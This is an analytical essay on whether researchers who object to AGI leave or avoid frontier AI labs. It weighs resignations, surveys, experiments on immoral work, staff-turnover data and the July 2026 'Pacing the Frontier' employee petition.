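The most widely read resignations may not be typical. Coxon's announcement had more than 100 million views within days, while Leike's had 6.1 million and Sharma's about 1 million, by Lichtenberg's figures. All three worked at leading labs and warned of serious danger. Lichtenberg suggests that the public was already turning against data centres by the time Coxon resigned. He also cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's work on "availability cascades", in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it. This can happen with true or false claims, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence for or against what he said.

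Most people leave without complaining publicly. Goldman named ten people besides Kokotajlo who had left OpenAI in 2024, and quoted a public complaint from only one, Leike. Resignations can also reveal little about opinion inside a company. More than 600 Google employees signed the letter against deals like the Google contract, but Turner knows of only one other person who left over that contract, René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Android. Others may have left without telling him, but even ten more would be a small fraction of those who objected.

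Departing researchers can also have financial reasons not to speak frankly. Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth as a result. OpenAI dropped the terms after they became public, and he kept the shares. Colleagues who signed before then had good reason to give an uncritical explanation for leaving, such as wanting a new challenge. Those who still own shares also lose money if a public warning lowers the company's value.

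Coxon's statement is more credible because he gave up his Anthropic shares while the company was preparing to sell stock to the public. He said he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owns shares in OpenAI, but he criticised OpenAI at least as harshly and wants a slowdown that would probably reduce its value too, so it is hard to think of a financial motive for what he did. Giving up the shares does not rule out other ordinary reasons for leaving, such as a bad manager or exhaustion.

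It is sometimes unclear whether someone chose to leave, or why they left. Two of xAI's founders, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, left within about a day of each other in February 2026 and posted friendly farewells. Elon Musk then said a reorganisation had "required parting ways with some people". That same week, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired a safety executive, Ryan Beiermeister, who had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague and that her dismissal was unrelated to any concern she had raised. She called the accusation "absolutely false".

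Researchers who leave may also give a better-sounding reason than the real one. Resigning over humanity's future sounds nobler than resigning over a missed promotion, and someone moving to an AI safety organisation has a professional reason to emphasise the danger. There is no sign that any of the ten did this, and their later choices mostly fit what they said. Leike went on working on alignment, Chughtai went to teach AI safety, and Turner declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team and was unemployed when he published his essay. But people who stay in the field may understate their concerns as well as exaggerate them. In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon says that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to "sound sensible" in the press and express more fear in private. If he is right, some researchers who left politely had stronger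 objections than they stated publicly.

None of the ten opposes AGI outright, but this is weak evidence about leavers in general and even weaker evidence about researchers who never joined a lab. If a quarter of all leavers rejected AGI outright, a random sample of ten would still include none of them about 6% of the time, and these ten are far from a random sample.

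## Whether objections, pay or other motives decide where researchers work

Moral objections keep some people out of some jobs, but the best evidence for this concerns weapons, harmful products and laboratory experiments, not AGI. Most researchers who left Google DeepMind in the past year went to another company that is trying to build AGI or something beyond it. Researchers and reporters mostly attribute such moves to money, shares, computing power, freedom to publish and the chance to start a company.

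### What researchers say they would do

For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues emailed a survey to 3,030 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences in autumn 2019, and 524 answered at least part of it. They asked how respondents would react if their own organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person's approval. On this question, 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign.

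That figure combines people who said they would resign with people who said they would threaten to. In Hirschman's terms, these are exit and voice, and someone who makes the threat may stay whatever the company does. Respondents were also more likely than non-respondents to work at universities, and many of them probably never expected to face the choice.

Among those who opposed such research, 75% said they would avoid working on the weapons themselves, compared with 42% who said they would resign or threaten to. Avoiding the work is practical at a company like Google, where most jobs have nothing to do with weapons. A company that exists to build AGI has fewer unrelated jobs for an employee who objects to it, so the same strength of objection might lead to more resignations there, or to fewer applications.

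Google's staff faced a similar choice in 2018 over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in images. About 3,000 employees signed a petition against the company's involvement, and several resigned. Even if a dozen had resigned, that would be 0.4% of the number who signed. But Google then decided not to renew the contract, so people who might have left over it no longer needed to.

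The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University asked about Pentagon work more broadly in 2020. It emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills at American companies, and 160 replied (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020, *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*). Of those who gave a view on Pentagon-funded AI projects, 38% felt positive about working on one, nearly 40% were neutral and fewer than a quarter felt negative. The response rate was 4%, so these shares are a rough guide at best.

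A small experiment in the CSET survey is more informative. Each person read about one of five imaginary contracts and said whether they would work on it. Of the 21 people who read about predicting extreme weather for disaster relief in America, 86% were willing. Of the 19 who read about headsets to make American soldiers more effective in battle, only eight (42%) were. Because the contracts were assigned at random, the difference probably comes from the purpose of the work. Yet when the researchers asked what people would do if their employer bid for the contract, resigning was one of the least popular answers. People may object less to headsets than to autonomous weapons, and these respondents all worked in industry, where resigning over a contract is a more realistic prospect.

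The same survey asked 72 people whether concerns about working with the Pentagon had ever affected their decisions. The concerns had most often influenced where they worked and which projects they took on. The question covers past behaviour, though the answers rely on memory. Few other survey questions can identify people who never joined an employer because they chose to stay away.

### What workers say they did

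Doteveryone, a British think tank that campaigned for responsible technology, commissioned a survey of 1,010 people in tech jobs in early 2019. Miller and Coldicutt (2019), in *People, Power and Technology*, report that 28% had seen their employer make a decision about a technology that they thought could harm people or society. Of those 287 people, 18% said they had left the company as a result, or about one in twenty of everyone surveyed.

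The figures for people working in AI were much higher. Of these workers, 59% had seen a potentially harmful decision and 27% of that group had left over it, so 16% of all the AI workers had quit a job for this reason. The report doesn't include the number of AI workers among the 1,010, but if there were 100, the 16% would be 16 people.

These answers describe what workers did, but the workers themselves gave the reasons, and people often leave a job for several reasons at once. Another result casts some doubt on how decisive the harm was. Among AI workers, 93% of those who reported a concern said it was resolved to their satisfaction, so at most 7% of those who had seen a harmful decision can have reported it and been dissatisfied. Since 27% of them left, at least 20 of every 27 leavers either never reported the problem or left despite being satisfied with the response. But the survey covered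 only people still in tech jobs, so it missed anyone who had objected strongly enough to leave the industry.

The harms they described included addictive features, excessive monitoring, products sold without proper testing, and automation that would put people out of work. Most of these complaints are about an employer's conduct, and only the one about automation resembles an objection to AGI.

A larger American survey suggests that more people leave tech companies because of how they are treated than because of what the companies make. Kurtz (2017) describes a poll of 2,000 people who had left tech jobs in the previous three years, in which 37% blamed unfairness or mistreatment and 22% said another employer had recruited them with a better opportunity. The sponsor, the Kapor Center for Social Impact, was studying mistreatment, which may have influenced the questions. But the result fits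 Timnit Gebru and Alex Hanna's complaints about Google better than it fits any theory about AGI.

### The price of an objection

Economists can measure an objection to a job by how much extra pay someone demands to take it anyway. Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, assume that a worker takes a job if the wage, minus the effort and her moral objection, is at least as good as her best alternative. They model the moral objection as her own aversion to immoral work multiplied by how immoral people generally think the job is.

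Suppose three equally skilled people could each earn 100 elsewhere for the same effort. The first doesn't mind working for a tobacco company, the second would want an extra 10 to work there, and the third an extra 50. If the company needs two workers and pays both the same, it has to offer 110, and the third person stays away. If it needs only one, it can pay 100, although two of the three people object to the work. The extra pay therefore depends on the most reluctant person the company needs to hire. A frontier lab that can fill its posts with people who like its goal doesn't have to pay extra to overcome objections, however many other researchers object.

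Swiss wage data fit this account. Schneider and colleagues asked people to rate how immoral various industries were, then compared the ratings with wages, adjusting for factors such as age, experience and managerial duties. Industries rated one standard deviation more immoral, a substantial but not extreme difference, paid between 7% and 15% more, depending on which industries were included and who rated them. This is only a correlation, and weapons and tobacco firms may pay well for other reasons that the data don't capture.

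Their laboratory experiments can isolate the moral part, and they measure how people behave when real money is at stake. In the first, 240 students in Zurich played a game in which they could gain by lying about a die roll, possibly at others' expense. The researchers classed the 66 who lied for gain as less moral and the other 174 as more moral. The students then competed in groups of six for short jobs advising a client, and stated the lowest pay they would accept. In some groups the advice was harmless. In others, the adviser had to recommend the one option out of ten that paid the client nothing and cut a donation to UNICEF by the cost of treating one child for malaria. The adviser also had to write that this option would save the most children.

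Nearly everyone wanted the harmless job, but the less moral students also applied for the harmful one in 91% of rounds, and the more moral students in 62%. Pay for harmless work settled close to 2.90 Swiss francs. Harmful work paid about 2.60 francs more on average, and the gap did not shrink over 15 rounds. More than a fifth of the more moral students never applied for the harmful job, although they could have asked for up to 50 francs a round, about 17 times the pay for harmless work.

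In the first experiment, students could refuse the harmful job to prevent harm, since an unfilled post meant no bad advice. In the second, with 354 students, refusing could not reduce the number of harmful jobs done, because four were available in every round and computer-controlled workers took any that the students refused. The job involved choosing a false statement about gun violence to show to other people, and moving money from a gun-safety charity to the National Rifle Association. Students who took the job could give up 0.20 francs of pay to move less money.

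Someone who cared only about results should have taken the job and limited the damage. This is essentially Holden Karnofsky's case for working at a frontier lab. The more moral students still applied less often than the others, in 79% of rounds compared with 97%. Pay for the harmful job stayed about 60% higher than pay for a version that moved money the other way. One participant preferred to walk out and lose the earnings, knowing this would not affect the final donations.

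Some results support Karnofsky's worry about who is left. Across the harmful and beneficial versions of the job, the more moral students gave up pay to improve the outcome in 40% of the jobs they did, and the less moral students in 16%. So the people most likely to avoid the harmful job would also have been the most likely to reduce its harm. But the people who took the harmful job behaved better than the researchers expected. They gave up pay to reduce the harm about a third of the time, twice as often as people in the beneficial job did to increase the good. Higher pay for the harmful job may explain part of this difference.

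Together the experiments show that some people will refuse work they think wrong even when somebody else will do it, which supports the critics of AGI who refuse on principle. They don't show how many AI researchers would refuse. Nearly all the students disapproved of helping the National Rifle Association in this way, whereas few AI researchers think nobody should ever build AGI. The stakes were also tiny. Someone who would do slightly distasteful work for an extra 15% is unlikely to turn down a lab that offers several times her university salary. Large pay packages should therefore overcome mild objections but not strong ones, such as those of the students who would not work even for 50 francs.

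### How many people leave each lab

Personnel records show what people did, but not why. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports an analysis by Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. In 2025, 22 of these researchers and engineers joined Anthropic for every one who left. The figure was 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. At Google DeepMind, it fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki Data sells this kind of information and calls its own the most accurate ever created (Zeki Data, 2025), so it has an interest in striking results.

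The ratio of hires to departures depends on hiring as much as on leaving, so it doesn't show that people are 11 times as likely to leave DeepMind as Anthropic. If two companies each have 1,000 staff and lose 100 in a year, but one hires 2,200 people and the other hires 200, their ratios are 22 and 2, although their staff are equally likely to leave.

Growth rates can separate the two. Zeki estimates that Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by 152% a year since 2022, OpenAI's by 97% and DeepMind's by 27%. If Anthropic starts a year with 1,000 such staff and grows at that rate, it ends with 2,520, so arrivals exceed departures by 1,520. With 22 arrivals for each departure, the net gain per departure is 21 people, which implies about 72 departures (1,520 divided by 21). The same calculation gives about 206 departures at OpenAI and 270 at DeepMind. Nolan gives no growth rate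 for Meta.

| Company | Arrivals per departure | Growth a year | Implied departures per 1,000 starting staff | Still there after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 | 152% | 72 | 80% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 | 97% | 206 | 67% |
| Google DeepMind | About 2 | 27% | 270 | 78% |
| Meta | 3 | – | – | 64% |

On this estimate, DeepMind loses people at less than four times Anthropic's rate, not 11 times. The gap between DeepMind and OpenAI also narrows. OpenAI's ratio is nearly three times DeepMind's, but OpenAI loses only about a quarter fewer people.

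The estimates are rough because the ratios and growth rates cover different periods. The growth rates are averages since 2022, while the ratios for Anthropic and OpenAI are for 2025 and DeepMind's is for a single quarter, which hadn't ended when Zeki compiled its data in August. DeepMind's estimate is the least reliable. If its staff grew by only 10% in the past year, a ratio of 2 would imply 100 departures per 1,000 instead of 270. Anthropic's low figure is partly due to its growth. After a year of such growth, more than half of its researchers would have been there for less than a year, and new employees have had little time to become disillusioned or to earn their shares.

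The last column of the table avoids that problem by following people from the date they joined. It shows the retention rate, which here is the share of new hires still employed after two years. The figures come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Fortune (2025) described them as covering people hired over the last two years, but most of those people could not yet have completed two years. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, the Anthropic figure is for people who joined between 2021 and early 2023. SignalFire (2026) is a newer report.

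By this measure, DeepMind retains staff almost as well as Anthropic. If people leave at a steady rate, its two-year retention of 78% means about 117 in every 1,000 leave each year, less than half the 270 that Zeki's figures imply. Both figures could be right, because SignalFire's data mostly cover the years before DeepMind's recent losses and include all employees, including sales staff and lawyers. SignalFire relies on LinkedIn profiles, and it counts the whole of Meta because Meta's AI division has no LinkedIn page. Neither source separates resignations from dismissals.

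SignalFire also reports that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse, and nearly 11 times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic. Here too, a difference in company size can make the ratio lopsided. If OpenAI had 4,000 engineers and Anthropic 1,000, and 2% of each group moved to the other company, 80 people would join Anthropic and 20 would join OpenAI. The ratio would be four to one even though engineers at each company found the other equally attractive. Anthropic was the smaller company, so these ratios exaggerate its appeal, though size perhaps doesn't explain the whole imbalance.

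Zeki's comparison found a "net loss" of expertise in language models at DeepMind by comparing percentages rather than numbers of people, so the number of specialists may still have grown. Language-model specialists were 19.2% of the people who left in the past year and 15.6% of those who joined. If two people joined for every one who left, DeepMind gained about 31 of these specialists for every 19 it lost.

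### Where the leavers go

Zeki found that 25% of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. So at least 60% moved to another company pursuing AGI or superintelligence. These people may have disliked DeepMind's conduct, and some may have chosen Anthropic for its reputation on safety. But few people who think nobody should build AGI would leave one frontier lab to work for another.

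The move to Meta is particularly hard to explain by moral concern. In 2019, researchers surveyed by Zhang and colleagues trusted Facebook, as Meta was then called, less than any other American technology company on the list to shape AI in the public's interest. They trusted DeepMind much more. Seven years later, one in five of those who left DeepMind went to Meta. Those who went may not share the respondents' opinions, and opinions of Meta may have changed. They may also trust Meta no more than anyone else does, and have gone because it paid them a great deal.

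The other 40% is an upper limit on the share who gave up working for those three companies, and it is little evidence of their reasons. Some will have gone to Microsoft, which has its own superintelligence team, or to start-ups with similar ambitions. Others may have retired, joined a university or taken up climate research, and a few may have left because they reject AGI. If DeepMind does lose 270 of every 1,000 researchers a year, 40% of those is 108. Even if all 108 left because they reject AGI, which is very unlikely, they would be about 11% of its researchers.

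Data on a much larger group of workers also show where people moved but not why. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) traces moves between firms from 2010 to 2022 using about 535 million employment records. The 10% of firms that hired the most people from AI jobs received 56% of all such moves in 2010 and 73% in 2022. But in the United States, only about 73% of the firms at the centre of the AI network were still there a year later, compared with about 91% in other kinds of work.

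AI workers are thus increasingly concentrated at a few firms, but which firms those are can change. One would expect this if people follow pay and prospects, which can change quickly, but a company's moral reputation can change quickly too. The study ends in 2022 and counts AI jobs at companies such as Walmart and General Motors, so it provides only background on the frontier labs' competition for staff. It also leaves out moves between firms headquartered in different regions, such as from Google's parent company to Mistral in France.

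None of these records includes people who never joined a lab. SignalFire reports on its website that 95% of people offered a job at Anthropic accept it. If that is right, refusals on moral grounds must be rare, because the other 5% includes people who refuse for any reason, such as a better offer or not wanting to move. But the figure leaves out everyone who never applied.

### Pay, shares, publishing and start-ups

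Five current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan why so many of their colleagues were leaving. They mentioned large cash offers from companies such as Meta and Microsoft, the chance to own shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before they went public, low morale, and frustration with Google's position in the AI race. The last reason is nearly the opposite of an objection to AGI, because an employee who is unhappy that Google is behind wants to be on a winning team.

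Pay is the best-documented motive. In January 2026 three founding members of Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, returned to OpenAI. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) quotes a former OpenAI researcher in touch with the start-up's staff, who said that the departures "have more to do with money than otherwise" and that OpenAI was offering "insane packages". This account is second-hand, and the researcher also mentioned frustration over the start-up's unclear product plans. One of the three, Barret Zoph, may not have left by choice, because Murati reportedly told staff that the company had dismissed him for unethical conduct. OpenAI said it did not share that concern.

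The appeal of shares depends partly on when researchers can sell them. Kahn and Goldman explain that Google and Meta have given some researchers stock they can sell within months, while shares in a young start-up might be worth billions one day or nothing. In early 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic fell between these cases, because both were still private but had talked of selling shares to the public within a year or two. Someone who moved to either company that spring might have been attracted by its mission, its shares or both.

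Computing power can also attract researchers who don't care much about pay. Testing a new way to train models may take thousands of chips, which established labs can supply more easily. But those labs also need chips to serve customers, so a researcher who wants to spend years on an uncertain idea may get more chips at a start-up with no customers.

Limits on publishing can make a lab less attractive to scientists. Nolan cites a Financial Times report that DeepMind introduced tougher internal reviews and a six-month delay for some papers on generative AI, so that competitors could not benefit from them. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, noticed that DeepMind's staffing figures worsened at about the same time. The limits may have contributed, but Meta's recruitment drive and Google's push to make products also happened in this period. A former DeepMind engineer said that people who joined before 2023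 thought they were joining a research lab, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". The engineer was objecting to the move away from open-ended research, but DeepMind was already pursuing general AI before that change.

Other researchers leave to start their own companies. David Silver, who led the work on DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, left after nearly 13 years to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first round of funding. In August 2026, Jeff Dean and three other well-known Google researchers left to start Discovery Loop. Hurd says such founders tend to bring friends with them. Those friends may be leaving to follow a colleague rather than because of any view about AI.

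Some accounts of how researchers choose where to work include moral judgement. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* lists money, computing power, a company's chances of leading the field, and whether its leaders will use their power responsibly as the things top researchers weigh. That last concern could lead a researcher to move from one frontier lab to another, but it would rarely keep her out of all of them, because a person who asks which company's leaders she can trust with AGI has usually accepted that someone will build it.

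Pay isn't the only thing that decides where researchers work. According to OODAloop, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in 2025 that he would not match Meta's offers because this would be unfair to equally talented colleagues who had not received one, and that employees were staying anyway. SignalFire attributes Anthropic's high retention to autonomy, flexible working and the popularity of its Claude models, and doesn't mention safety. However, the value of Anthropic's shares was rising quickly, so an employee who turned down Meta was not necessarily giving up money.

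Resignations that cost people money, such as Jacob Coxon's, are easier to interpret than moves that made them richer. Thousands of academics also give up money by staying at universities that pay a fraction of what the labs offer. They must value something more than the extra money, but it may be their students, their freedom to publish or the town where their children go to school. No one can tell from their pay whether they also think that nobody should build AGI.

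## Whether the labs are left with people who agree with their goal

People who reject AGI outright have the least reason to join a frontier lab, so most of the labs' staff probably accept the goal. But many are afraid of what they are building, and some say so publicly under their own names. No published survey appears to have asked lab employees whether anyone should build AGI, so the evidence comes mainly from a few interviews, a petition and a few employees' posts.

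### What lab researchers and academics believe

In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed their 25 participants about a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and use it to build still better AI. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Seven participants worked at frontier labs and four used to. Nine were academics, from doctoral students to professors. Three worked at other companies and two at non-profits.

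Severin Field, the first author, read the transcripts and grouped recurring ideas into themes. The team used Anthropic's Claude to sort participants into categories, such as those who saw a clear path to automated AI research and those who saw major obstacles. They gave Claude one anonymised transcript at a time and allowed "unsure" as an answer.

Most of the lab researchers saw a fairly clear path. The academics and the former lab researchers were divided, and several academics thought that AI would first need a conceptual breakthrough, for instance in telling a truly original idea from a mediocre one. Yet 20 of the 25 participants called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and those who expressed little concern were mostly academics. If the labs simply attracted people who think AGI is harmless, one would expect the least concerned participants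 to be mostly lab researchers.

Participants explained the gap in several ways. People at the labs mentioned self-selection, with "deep believers" moving there from universities. A former lab researcher put more weight on experience, saying that insiders had watched the models improve year after year while the arguments that progress would stop "just turned out to be false". A professor described scepticism as part of academic culture, and a doctoral student said that anyone who raised the idea of an intelligence explosion risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Some sceptics pointed out that labs have a reason to exaggerate because they need to impress investors.

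All the lab researchers said that they and their colleagues regularly discussed self-improving AI and were encouraged to. So part of the gap may be in what people feel free to say rather than what they believe, although the interviews were anonymous.

The remark about deep believers is an impression, and the study gives no count of them. The remark is also about what people expect, and someone can believe deeply that AGI is coming while wishing it weren't. None of the 14 interview questions asked whether AGI was worth building.

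The study has other limits, most of which the paper acknowledges. The researchers did not choose participants at random. They found seven by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", eight through conference workshops, and ten through recommendations and professional contacts, including contacts from a programme that trains alignment researchers. People who never think about such scenarios were unlikely to be invited. The researchers asked participants to suggest others who might disagree with them, which adds variety but doesn't make the group representative. Because Field alone developed the themes, nobody knows whether a second reader would have found the same ones.

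Academics are an imperfect comparison group. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI experts may contain too many optimists about the field. Someone who thinks AI is a bad idea is unlikely to spend five years on a doctorate in it, so universities have lost some objectors before the labs start hiring.

### How sorting and persuasion can look the same

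Suppose there are 1,000 qualified researchers, of whom 300 object to AGI. If 20% of the objectors and 60% of the rest join frontier labs, the labs get 60 objectors and 420 others. Objectors then make up 12.5% of the researchers at the labs (60 of 480) and 46% of those elsewhere (240 of 520).

The same 12.5% can arise without self-selection. If objectors and others are equally likely to join, 480 recruits will include 144 objectors. If working there then changes the minds of 84 of them, 60 objectors remain. This kind of change is called an exposure effect. Resignations can also produce the same figure, if 96 of the 144 objectors leave and everyone else stays.

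| | Objectors rarely join | Objectors join and change their minds | Objectors join and then leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectors hired | 60 | 144 | 144 |
| Others hired | 420 | 336 | 336 |
| Objectors who change their minds | 0 | 84 | 0 |
| Objectors who leave | 0 | 0 | 96 |
| Objectors still on the staff | 60 | 60 | 48 |
| Total staff | 480 | 480 | 384 |
| Objectors' share of staff | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

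A survey of lab staff could not show which of these histories happened. Surveying outsiders as well would not settle the question, because nobody knows how many researchers objected to begin with. If objectors rarely join, 46% of outsiders object, compared with only 30% if objectors join and change their minds. But a survey that found 12.5% objecting inside the labs and 46% outside would also be consistent with 46% of all researchers having once objected, if objectors joined as readily as anyone else and nearly three-quarters of the objectors who joined changed their minds.

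Surveying the same researchers before they apply for jobs and again a year or two later could separate the explanations. If objectors rarely join labs, this would be visible in the survey, and the answers of those who do join need not change. If labs change people's minds, their answers would shift after they start. The study would also have to follow people who stayed outside, since news about AI changes their minds too. Even then, objectors who accept a lab job may already have been easier to persuade than those who refuse one.

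Working at a lab can also turn people into objectors. Jacob Coxon accepted Anthropic's reasoning when he joined and rejected it four months later. If 42 of the 420 non-objectors in the example became objectors after joining, objectors would make up 21% of the staff instead of 12.5%, and a survey would understate the original self-selection. The former lab researcher's remark about experience suggests that people may become objectors because watching models improve convinces them that AGI is close. In the University College London survey, people who thought AGI inevitable were more likely to fear losing control of it.

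People who come to share a lab's goal after joining it aren't necessarily biased. They see unreleased models and may learn something that outsiders don't know. In July 2026 Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote that AI models did more of the team's work every month, including designing experiments and analysing the results. A researcher who joined that team doubting that AI could help with research would have had good reason to reconsider.

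### The Pacing the Frontier statement

The clearest evidence of concern inside the labs is *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition that employees of AI companies published on 28 July 2026. It says that AI could help create a dramatically better future, but that this is not guaranteed. According to the petition, the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and there is a real risk that AI will then advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". The petition adds that society may need more time, but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone together.

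The petition's only request is American support for an international effort to develop those tools. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the petition, according to The Decoder.

The copy that akrolsmir saved on the day of publication lists 1,134 signatories. A day later there were 1,224, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* reported more than 1,290 and mentioned a new signatory, OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. By early August the programmer Simon Willison reported 1,324. Growth then seems to have almost stopped, because Nolan still gave the total as more than 1,300 in September.

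Anthropic's employees supplied 533 of the first 1,134 signatures, or 47%. OpenAI's supplied 330, Google's 191 and Meta's 62. Mowshowitz noticed that xAI was missing. He also reproduced a calculation by Andrew Trask, who divided each company's signatures by its number of employees on LinkedIn. By that measure, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's.

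These percentages are rough. The staff totals seem to cover all kinds of employees, and the signatories included a recruiter and several salespeople as well as researchers. The figure for DeepMind is probably too high, because some of the Google employees who signed work elsewhere in the company, such as its cloud business. The staff total of 10,219 is far too small to cover all of Google.

Anthropic's employees were still about three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's. One would expect this if worried researchers choose Anthropic over its rivals, as Coxon did. But Anthropic endorsed the petition and its chief executive signed it, so its employees risked little by signing. OpenAI also endorsed it. The petition is an example of what Hirschman called voice, but the signatories addressed it to the government, and their employers agreed with them.

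A missing signature is also weak evidence of what someone believes. The 90% of Anthropic's staff who did not sign may include people who think AI is safe, people who wanted a stronger text, and people who did not read it.

People with quite different views could sign. By the end of the first day, 70 of the signatories had left comments, which akrolsmir also copied. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that the world may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or "an indefinite ban on AI development". Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its lead. Grace Atwood of Anthropic took slowing down to mean moving effort into safety research rather than doing less research. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thought good outcomes were the most likely.

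No one says in any of the 70 comments that AGI should never be built. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager at Anthropic, comes closest. She wrote that the industry is trying to build things smarter than humans without knowing how to control them, and called this "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do", especially without international rules. At the other end, an OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy signed but wrote, "I'm not in favor of stopping", and promised to fight any permanent pause.

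The objections that AGI harms marginalised groups or is a confused scientific goal hardly appear either. One Meta employee listed discrimination among risks that included loss of control and the concentration of power. Such objections are rare partly because the petition was about speed. A researcher who thinks AGI is a bad idea altogether would also have been reluctant to sign a text that opens with the promise of a better future, so the list of signatories is a poor place to look for such people.

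Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, complained that the petition was "softpedaling" and should have mentioned an option to stop. Mowshowitz also preferred that wording but thought it would have lost many signatories. If he is right, many who signed were worried enough to want brakes but unwilling to say that they might need to stop.

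### Afraid of AGI and still building it

When Coxon resigned in September 2026, Evan Hubinger agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Fortune (2026) counted at least five prominent resignations or group statements about safety from frontier labs since 2023, and cited Hubinger's public support as one of the differences between Coxon's resignation and the earlier cases.

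The 10% is Hubinger's personal estimate, not a company forecast, as The Next Web points out. It is less extreme than it sounds, because according to Nolan, the typical researcher in AI Impacts' 2022 survey also gave a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly severe from losing control of advanced AI. But Hubinger's estimate covers only ten years, so he is probably more worried than that researcher was.

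Samuel Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said developers keep going because of commercial incentives and because they believe they are in a race with others who would build AI less safely or abuse it. Marks wrote that many staff "desperately want to slow down" and that the petition was meant to express this. That describes signatories such as Carroll well, but not Hadfield or viemccoy. Marks stays at Anthropic hoping that safety research will make extinction less likely.

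Marks also claimed that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. This is an insider's impression, without figures. If it is true, it has at least two possible explanations, which correspond to the first two columns of the table. Senior people may have joined when Anthropic was small and known mainly for worrying about safety, whereas recent recruits joined a famous company with valuable shares. Or senior people may have become more afraid because they know more about unreleased models and the state of the safety work.

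Some people at OpenAI have similar fears. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, wrote that "a genuine loss of control event is entirely possible if we do not act", Axios reported. Ball signed the petition without knowing whether a slowdown would ever be necessary. Geoff Penington, also of OpenAI, used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find, and now half wishes they were harder. Axios reporters spent months talking to dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI and found them increasingly frightened, although employees who talk to journalists may be more worried than the rest.

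None of this shows that these people reject AGI as a goal, since someone can fear AGI and still want it built. Neither Hubinger nor Marks wrote that nobody should ever build it, and the people who most firmly reject the goal are often not afraid of it. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender oppose the pursuit of AGI but doubt that anyone is close to building it. A survey that measured opposition by asking about extinction would count Hubinger as an opponent and Hanna as a supporter, though what they have said suggests the reverse.

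Some outsiders think it is worse to fear AGI and stay at the company building it than to be unaware of the danger. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found the responses of Coxon's colleagues more shocking than the resignation. The colleagues make the familiar argument that careful people do more good inside. Whether or not they are right, this belief explains how a company can keep employees who think its product might kill everyone. Such a company has lost the people who would not help build AGI under these conditions, but has kept many who are just as frightened and think they should help build it.

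### What a lab loses when people leave

Even a few departures can damage a lab's safety work. If a lab has 1,000 researchers, 100 of whom work on safety, and 20 of those 100 resign, it loses 2% of its researchers but 20% of its safety staff. Something similar happened at OpenAI in 2024, when nearly half of the people working on AGI safety left, by Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate.

A lab can rebuild its safety teams. The petition's signatories in July 2026 included OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, and several colleagues who research alignment or ways to monitor AI systems. But the signatures don't show whether the new teams are as large, experienced or influential as the old ones.

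When safety researchers leave a lab, the world loses less safety work than the lab does, because many of them continue it elsewhere. Jan Leike went to Anthropic and Josh Engels to METR. Researchers at one lab can also publish methods that other labs use. But if the worried researchers all gather at Anthropic, the companies that most need them will have fewer people to apply those methods or notice when something goes wrong.

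The effect on internal dissent is harder to predict, because losing one person could make a lab much quieter. Suppose five researchers dislike a decision. The boldest will complain whatever the others do, another will complain if one colleague already has, another if two have, and so on, so all five complain. If the boldest had already resigned, nobody would go first, and managers would hear nothing from the other four, even though they dislike the decision just as much.

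Coxon's resignation had the opposite effect, at least briefly, since Hubinger and Marks spoke up within about a day. Some people also speak up first and leave later. Coxon, Engels and Bilal Chughtai all signed the petition in July, and all three had left their labs by the end of September. They may have decided that speaking up was not enough, or they may already have been planning to leave. Three people out of more than 1,100 is a tiny share, and the petition's organisers had not asked anyone to resign.

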